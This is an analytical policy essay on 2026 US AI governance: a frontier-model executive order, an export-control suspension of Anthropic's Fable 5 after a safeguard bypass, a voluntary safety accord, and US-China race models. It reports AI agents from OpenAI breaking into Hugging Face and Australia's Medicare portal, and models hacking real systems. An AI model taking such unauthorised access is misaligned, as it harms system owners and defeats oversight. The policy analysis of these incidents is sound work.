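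The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) applies to "covered frontier models", which are those that score above a threshold in classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design the tests. The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, whose testing body CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models, has only a consulting role.

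This definition is narrow because it depends on hacking ability. A model could invent sources, deceive its supervisors or give expert help with biological weapons and still not qualify if it was poor at hacking. The order would affect the minister's disability agent only if the underlying model was good at hacking, and even then the tests would not measure how the agent decides claims.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can fix their own software before criminals have a similar model. The order places the 30 days before release to these partners, so the public might wait longer.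 News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

The government cannot compel any of this. The order expressly states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or clearance. Officials who found something alarming during the 30 days could warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay the release. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

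The agencies' deadline fell on August 1. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in early August but would not publish it, which annoyed smaller AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, urged Trump to release the framework.

Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because criminals could use published tests of hacking ability to learn which models to look for, and developers could train their models to get a particular score. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials choose the trusted partners fairly without knowing how they choose.

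### The export-control order of June 12

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models, his administration forced two of them off the market.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday, June 12, officials telephoned Anthropic. According to a source close to the company, they asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes and gave no details.

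Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the formal directive barred all foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Export controls usually restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad. But the rules also count giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the directive could apply to foreigners working in Anthropic's offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the government had used these powers against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

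Anthropic's statement cites only "national security authorities" as the basis for the directive. The Commerce Department's usual authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress exempted decisions under that act from the law that normally lets courts review agency decisions. If the department relied on the 2018 act, Anthropic could have challenged the directive in court on little more than constitutional grounds.

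The executive order did not prevent any of this. Its disclaimer of a licensing power applies only to its own section on frontier models, and it leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

### Two accounts of the shutdown

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls. In the administration's account, officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. Amazon and five other companies then found a weakness in Fable that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities, and Anthropic did not take the request to fix it seriously enough. The official said the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Officials felt Anthropic could have avoided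 the controls by engaging more.

A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Fox Business also cites a source close to the company who said it had never refused to fix an issue. Anthropic argued publicly that the weakness was minor and that no developer could release a model if the government withdrew every model with a flaw of this size.

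When the controls ended, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company added that researchers at CAISI had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

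Both versions of the telephone call come from anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot establish who said what. Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. It named the models it had compared, so other researchers with the report could check its claim, whereas the officials who spoke to Fox Business offered no technical evidence that the weakness had exposed Mythos's full abilities. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and is also the source for CAISI's favourable verdict.

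The administration's decision looks more reasonable given what it knew on June 12. Three days after the release of what may have been the world's best hacking model, a large cloud company had found a way around its safeguards. Officials could not be sure how much further others might get. A suspension could be reversed in weeks, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. Anthropic had also spent months publicly warning how dangerous the model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

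This is a good argument for having some power to act quickly, but export control was a strange power to use. A ban on foreign users leaves an American criminal free to exploit the same weakness. This ban stopped misuse at home only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones and had to disconnect them all. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, pointed out that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while barring British users from an American model. He could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extremely hawkish.

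On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers would not use the word that way here, since the dispute was about people misusing the model, not the model's own goals.

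The episode also suggests that pre-release testing has limits. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found something within three days, and a 30-day review might have missed it too.

Kingdon's account does not explain this order well, although export control could be seen as a ready-made proposal waiting for a problem. There was little or no political opening, and officials did not need one because they already had a legal power, which they used within days. Kingdon studied policies that needed agreement from many people, and emergency powers exist so that governments can act without it.

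### The accord of September 29

By September the political pressure was much greater. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had hacked real systems, and Amodei had called for a joint slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Many communities were also opposing new data centres, and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

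Trump had dismissed Amodei's warning as a hoax, but on September 29 he invited Amodei and other technology executives to the White House. Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

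Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
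- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

This is broader than the June order because it covers alignment as well as hacking. The promise about unintended access covers what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face and Medicare. The first layer also applies during training, because a model can do damage before it goes on sale.

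The audit is weaker than it may sound because the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company itself intended. If a developer's policy is to review one in every thousand of its agents' runs, and staff review exactly that many, the auditor can report that the control is operating as intended, even if that is far too few to catch a break-in. The company also hires the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

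The accord contains no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Trump argued that the companies would police one another because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. This argument has some merit, since customers can leave and victims can sue. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. But customers and courts can respond only to failures they know about, and the Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach for almost three months.

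The Federal Trade Commission might be able to give the promises some legal force, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has sometimes treated a broken public promise as deception. However, Duball noticed that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but saw gaps. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of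 the steps in the accord, or had promised to. Zuckerberg himself called the accord only a start.

Little happened in public for two months. Then, on December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

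None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without being audited. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who called Anthropic a "hostile party" in March, and he now helps supervise the company's promises.

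Kingdon's account explains why the accord came when it did. The incidents drew attention to a problem, audits were a familiar proposal, and an election was close. It does not explain why the accord was so mild, because Kingdon was mainly interested in how subjects get onto the agenda, and a subject that gets there can still lead to a document without penalties. The explanation for that depends on who was involved and what they wanted. Brockman and his wife, for example, had given US$25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not prove that they influenced the terms, but the companies plainly had better access to the president than their critics did.

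### Speed, force, evidence and appeal

| | Executive order, June 2 | Export-control order, June 12 | Accord, September 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Agencies had 60 days to design the review | Immediate | First deadlines about three months after signing |
| Legal force | Binds agencies but not developers | Bound Anthropic | None |
| Evidence required | Classified tests of hacking ability | No published standard | An auditor's finding on whether controls work as intended |
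| Scope for appeal | No enforceable rights, but developers can decline to take part | Probably very limited in court | Nothing to appeal, since companies can ignore it |

The measure with the most legal force had the least published evidence behind it and probably the weakest right of appeal. This could discourage companies from telling officials about even small flaws in their own models. Amazon's researchers found a flaw in a model, the government heard about it, and the model became unavailable worldwide. Anthropic's experience might also teach companies to answer the government's calls very quickly, which is presumably what the administration wanted.

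The export-control order also made the voluntary measures harder to refuse. When Fable returned, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, report serious weaknesses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, but the executive order could only have asked for it. An official might fairly count these promises as a success. But one company made them after private negotiations under pressure, and its competitors have no duty to match them.

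In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging weaknesses in safeguards. The scale rates a weakness by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June weakness would score very low on the first measure. Companies benefit from a scale that rarely justifies a recall, so the government would need to set the thresholds itself.

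Officials can act quickly while companies keep a right of appeal. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately, and the airline can get a quick review from a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board. A similar law for AI could let officials suspend a model for two weeks and then require them to show their evidence to a judge. Such a law would have protected the public in June at least as well as a ban on foreigners did, and Anthropic would have learned what it was accused of.

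### Congress and the November elections

Only Congress can create a power like this, and it has not passed a general law on AI safety. The main obstacle has been pre-emption, meaning that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In early June, members of both parties released a draft that would have set up a national framework and temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another law firm, Mintz (2026), reported that opposition to pre-emption had stalled the effort by August.

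A developer that sells one model across the country would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. But New York and California already have laws on frontier models, and Illinois has become the first state to require independent safety audits of them. Senators from these states have little reason to trade an existing law for a federal one that may be weaker. As states pass more laws, companies have more to gain from a national standard, but states also have more to lose from one.

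Trump has opposed federal legislation too. Johnson gave another reason for the delay in September, saying that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI "obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". Rapid progress is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, since they would soon be out of date, but requiring audits and prompt incident reporting would make sense however capable the models became. The accord itself states that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

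Kingdon's account is hard to reconcile with the summer of 2026, when there was a widely recognised problem, a bipartisan proposal and a worried public, but no statute. A defender could reply that the president's opposition left the political opening incomplete. That may be true, but if the opening includes the consent of everyone who can block a law, the account is reduced almost to the claim that laws pass when nobody blocks them.

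In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also noted that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly, and concluded that strong legislation had become much more likely.

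A new Democratic majority still could not pass most bills alone. It would need Republican votes to reach 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Democrats could try attaching AI rules to a bill that the president badly wants. Congress used the annual defence act, for instance, to ban DeepSeek from the Pentagon.

Control of the committees will matter sooner, because the majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. A committee could demand the unpublished testing framework, the evidence behind the June 12 directive, or the contracts between the six companies and their new auditors. Unlike Britain's AISI, it would not have to rely on the companies' goodwill.

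Some of the industry now wants binding rules as well. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and a debate about legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Such testing would fall mostly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the strongest models, and less on Microsoft. Still, the proposal makes it harder to argue that all technology companies oppose regulation.

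Trump might find it easiest to sign a bill that made the accord compulsory, since vetoing commitments he had signed himself would be awkward. But unless Congress also changed the accord's wording, the law would require auditors to check only that each company's controls worked as the company intended.

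## Whether competition with China rules out stronger safeguards

If Congress tried to make the September accord compulsory, it would face Trump's most frequent objection to AI rules, that they could let China overtake the United States. This objection does not depend on AI systems being trustworthy. A president could believe everything his advisers tell him about misbehaving agents and still decide that doing much about them would carry too great a risk of losing the lead to China.

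### The argument in leaders' own words

Eight days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a reporter asked Trump about stronger regulation. "We're looking at controls," he replied, according to IANS's *AI bigger than internet, US must maintain lead over China, says Trump*. But he added that China "has virtually no controls", and that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "all of a sudden, we come in second to China".

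Trump was firmer in September. The day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help address the risks. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he wrote on September 21 that he would not "stifle Growth" of AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

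Trump's allies make the same case. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said losing the US lead over China would threaten national security. David Sacks has pointed out that other countries also have advanced AI labs, and has claimed that those labs would not face similar restrictions.

None of them has set the argument out formally, but it seems to have four premises:

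1. Leadership in AI brings a large and lasting advantage.
2. China will not slow down if the United States does.
3. Safeguards cost a meaningful part of the American lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the added risk from untrustworthy systems.

The argument needs all of them. If safeguards cost almost no time, for example, it does not matter how valuable the lead is.

### How large the lead is and whether it will last

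The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (July 2025) described AI as a technology that would shape defence and prosperity "for decades to come". That is a good reason to want AI, but a country can benefit from a technology for decades even if another country had it first.

Being first clearly helps for a while, for example in fixing software flaws before a rival can exploit them. For the advantage to last, the lead has to sustain itself. Recursive self-improvement could do this, since the country with the best AI would also have the best automated researchers, and a lead of months might grow into years. In that case the premise is right. Without that effect, the record so far suggests that a large lead is hard to keep. DW reported in summer 2026 that China had gone from as much as five years behind to just a few months, despite American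 limits on its access to advanced chips.

Estimates of the current gap between American and Chinese models vary enough that politicians can find one to support almost any position. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed by 6%, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In December, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026) reported a much wider gap in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). On Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which was 28% lower than Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65.

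The gap widened because Artificial Analysis changed its index at the end of October, not because Chinese models had become worse. It added realistic software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi thinks the new version is fairer, because what matters now is whether a model can do long and difficult work by itself. Developers also find it harder to train for questions they have not seen. The wider gap is therefore probably more accurate for the most demanding tasks, while the narrower ones may be a better guide to routine work.

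Estimates in months are more useful because safeguards take time. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Mozilla estimated in a report that Chinese open-weight models were only four months behind, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Success in AI also depends on more than having the best model. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution finds it hard to call the contest a race because the United States and China want such different things from AI. Cheaper models can sometimes outperform stronger ones because users can afford to let them work on a problem for much longer. A country could also rank second on every index and still gain more from AI if its hospitals and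 factories used it more.

Trump says the United States leads "by a lot" but also that modest restrictions could put it in second place. The larger the lead, the harder it is to see how a month of testing could erase it.

### China's own controls

China does regulate AI, contrary to Trump's claim that it has virtually no controls. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) notes that Beijing introduced a major set of AI rules in 2021. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In that respect China is stricter than the United States, where government testing before release is voluntary.

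But Chinese regulators are mainly worried about what a chatbot says, particularly about politics. A developer can satisfy them and still build an agent that breaks into other people's computers. GLM-5.2, for instance, refused none of CAISI's ten software-attack tasks. So Trump's description of China's rules is wrong, but the rules don't show that China would limit the AI abilities that worry safety institutes.

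Chinese leaders say they want more oversight. President Xi Jinping called for strong regulation at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and on September 23 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as open to international oversight within the UN. Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi's position.

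China gives up little by making these statements. A country that is behind would gain from rules that slow the leader, and under a consensus-based framework it could block any rule it disliked. American officials would be right to want more than a speech before assuming that China would slow down too.

Another reply is that if the United States slowed down, China would have to as well. Chinese developers have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributes this to a shortage of computing power, and estimates that China has about a tenth as much as America. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it is pulling, who slows down when the boat does.

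An American slowdown would slow China to some extent, but Chinese companies could keep advancing for a while after American companies stopped. If American companies paused for six months and Chinese companies, eight months behind, kept their usual pace, the lead would shrink to two months. Chinese companies would find it harder to pass the American frontier than to reach it, because they would have nothing more advanced to copy. As Qi notes, American companies are also trying to stop distillation. The more they succeed, the more Chinese developers would have to rely on their own research and chips, and the less an American slowdown would slow them.

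The administration can also protect the lead by limiting China's access to chips. Yet in December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, with a 25% tariff and sales capped at half the number Nvidia sells to American customers. Sheehan told PolitiFact that the sales erode some of America's advantage. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and give Nvidia money for research. They may be right, but a government willing to give up some of its lead for those benefits could also give up some for safety.

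### What safeguards cost in time

The June order on frontier models gave the government up to 30 days to review a model. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the industry had asked for 14. Johnson's article reports that supporters of the industry got the order changed so that government review would not delay releases. The table compares these review periods and a six-month pause with the two estimates, in months, of the American lead.

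| Delay | Share of an eight-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6% | 11% |
| 30 days | 12% | 25% |
| 90 days | 37% | 74% |
| Six months | 75% | 150% |

A six-month pause by the United States alone could use up its entire lead over China, so the premise that safeguards endanger that lead is sound for that proposal. It is much weaker for a 30-day test, and it hardly applies to incident reporting, outside audits or better records of what agents do. These require money and staff time, but a company can do them while it builds the next model.

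The percentages are also upper limits in most cases, because testing a model delays its release but need not delay research. If researchers keep working while officials test a finished model, every model comes out a month late, but the delay does not grow, so the country loses only one month in total. If developers had to stop all research during each test, four releases a year would delay research by four months a year, and an eight-month lead would be gone in two years. A government that wants to require testing and keep its lead should therefore let research continue, although this would not address dangers that arise inside a company before release.

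Weak safeguards can also cause delays, because a country that releases untrustworthy models quickly may soon have to withdraw them. Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days because of doubts about its safeguards, longer than the 14-day review that some companies had wanted. Another two weeks of testing might not have saved time, though, since Fable 5 had already been tested for weeks.

Distrust may do the most harm in defence, where, as the AI Action Plan acknowledged, unpredictable AI is hard to use. A commander who doubts a targeting system will either not use it or tell staff to check every target by hand, which loses the speed the system was supposed to provide. An army with the second-best model could then have an advantage if its soldiers had good reason to rely on it.

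The Pentagon replied in its January strategy that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Armies at war accept equipment that they would reject in peacetime, and a commander who is losing may use a doubtful system because the alternative is defeat. But the system will hit the wrong target just as often, however urgently it is needed. Discovering its faults through peacetime testing does less harm than discovering them in combat.

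Even within the administration, not everyone thinks competition with China rules out safeguards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make AI companies liable for what they build. Former President Barack Obama objected that the government does not rely on lawsuits to keep airlines, drugs and food safe. Liability would also slow American companies, because developers afraid of being sued would test for longer, and it would probably affect Chinese companies less. If the United States can accept that disadvantage, competition with China is not enough of a reason to reject a month of testing.

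### Comparing the two dangers

Trump's simplest defence of the last premise is that the risks are not real. He told reporters in Ireland that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". If he is right, competition with China is irrelevant, because safeguards against risks that don't exist would waste money even without a rival.

A more careful defender would accept the danger but argue that American restraint cannot remove it. If the United States slows down and China builds an uncontrollable system, Americans face the same disaster and have also lost the lead. This is the best version of the argument, and some people who want a slowdown partly support it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI risks, warned that without China's cooperation, the world could end up running "the same race", with equal danger.

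How much American safeguards can achieve depends on how much of the danger comes from American models, which is probably most of it at present. American companies build the most capable models, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. If Chinese models became as capable, American safeguards would cover a smaller share of the danger.

Poor safeguards on American models also help America's rivals, whose hackers can use those models even if their own country is behind in AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that foreign actors, including some in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for cyber operations, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. Google reported similar attempts to misuse Gemini.

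### The race model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The competition argument assumes that staying ahead requires giving up safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off mathematically, which helps to show when the argument works.

In the two-team version, each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

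Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks the other team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by an amount D (the paper uses the symbol Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The rival would then win, and its expected value would be just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

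s(1 − e) ≥ s − D.

This simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies it, so s = min(1, D/e), and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

The leader cannot just be safer, because that could give the rival a reason to race. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the rival, but overtaking with a safety level just under 0.5 would be worth almost 0.5, so the rival would cut its precautions and race. If the leader chose 0.6, both options would be worth 0.3 to the rival, and it would stay behind.

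The lead is the same in all three rows, so the increase in the chance of disaster from zero to 70% is due to hostility alone. The model also partly supports Trump's position, because a larger lead reduces the risk. When e is 1, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 50%.

However, the lead helps only because the leader gives it up for safety. When e is 1, the leader gives up exactly 0.3 of its score, its whole lead, which leaves it level with a rival that takes no precautions. Trump wants to keep the lead and expects winning to take care of the risks, but in this model a leader who gave up none of its lead for safety would win and then cause a disaster.

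### The assumptions behind the numbers

Nobody can measure D or e for the United States and China, so the 70% figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. The results also depend heavily on the model's assumptions about speed, winning and risk.

The teams gain speed at a fixed rate by giving up safety. If giving up all safety gained a team only half as much speed, the rival would have to cut its safety by twice as much to overtake, and the leader could choose a safety level of min(1, 2D/e). With D at 0.3 and e at 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%. The actual delay from testing therefore matters a great deal, because even bitter rivals can adopt a safeguard that barely slows them down.

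The model describes a single race in which the winner gets everything. This fits a future in which self-improving AI gives one country a decisive advantage. It fits less well if AI keeps improving gradually and each side copies the other, because the country that comes second one year can then come first the next.

Both teams are also assumed to agree about the danger and to suffer equally from a disaster. A government that thinks the risks are a hoax would not be deterred by them. If only one side believed that, the cautious side could not count on its rival to stay behind, and the outcome could be worse than the table suggests.

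The teams in the model cannot make agreements either. Armstrong and colleagues say that reducing enmity, sharing discoveries or merging projects would lower the risk, and that teams might agree to take more precautions than they would choose alone.

In the same model, information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an e of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 67% if both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because teams that discover they are close take more risks. Published tests of how far behind China is could have this effect, although ministers need such tests to judge the models they buy.

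Which developer is in second place may matter most for American policy, because the leader in the model adjusts its safety to its nearest rival. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's best model scores 65, which is 3 points ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google and 18 points ahead of the best Chinese model. These scores are not the D in the formula, but they suggest that much of the pressure to cut corners comes from inside the United States. A law that held all American developers to the same standard would relieve that pressure, and the companies could then give up some of their larger lead over China to improve safety.

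### When safer technology tempts rivals to take risks

Research that makes AI safer without slowing it down may not be enough to avoid this problem, according to a later model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states compete to use a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, and in each period it can wait or act. If it acts, it chooses between a more capable version and a weaker, safer one. The more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

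Safety research makes any given AI system less dangerous, but it can also lead a state to use a system it would otherwise have avoided, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose a state can choose a modest AI weapon with a 2% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance, and prefers the modest one. Researchers then reduce the powerful weapon's risk to 10%, and the state decides that the extra power is worth the risk. The chance of disaster has risen from 2% to 10%, even though the research succeeded. If researchers had reduced the risk to 1%, the switch would have made everyone safer.

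Stafford and colleagues find that beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk. More hostile states reach this level sooner because they tend to use the dangerous version anyway, so safety research does less to encourage its use.

In the model, a bigger lead is also not always safer. A country that is far behind may give up, and one that is level may have no need to gamble. The danger comes from a hostile country that is close enough to win, but only by cutting corners on safety. If that country catches up, the shared risk falls. Whether China is in that position depends partly on whether its leaders think a gap of four to eight months is too large to close or small enough to be worth gambling on.

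None of this is an argument against safeguards that governments enforce. Risk compensation happens because a state is free to switch to a more dangerous version of AI. A government can prevent that switch at home by banning the more dangerous version or requiring evidence that it is safe enough. But its rules don't bind a rival, so if the American government published its safety research, it might make Chinese AI less dangerous or encourage China to use something more powerful.

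### Europe's postponement

The European Union has already backed down on some of its AI rules, so it is a useful test of how much competition matters. The AI Act, its main AI law, imposes duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, so it would cover the minister's disability agent. Companies must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and make their systems suitably accurate. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027.

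An amendment delayed the first group by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by a year, to August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first group's original start date, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Competitiveness was part of the reason. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on Europe's economy had warned that regulation was holding back technology companies, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed one in November, in a package to reduce administrative costs for businesses.

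But the Commission also had a practical problem, because the Act's technical standards were late. The Act sets general goals, and the standards are supposed to turn them into steps a company can follow. A company that meets the standards can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duties. European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and by that autumn they were aiming for the end of 2026. Without the standards, a hospital supplier would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and risk a fine if it guessed wrong.

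The dates suggest that the missing standards can explain most of the delay. The original timetable gave companies about 15 months between the release of the standards and the start of the first group of duties. If the standards arrive at the end of 2026, companies will have about 11 months under the new timetable.

The lack of finished standards is a weaker explanation for how much the EU postponed. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards bodies fail to deliver, which might have allowed an earlier start. The EU also postponed a duty on public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, although officials can do much of that work without a technical standard. The wish to reduce burdens on organisations seems to explain that delay better.

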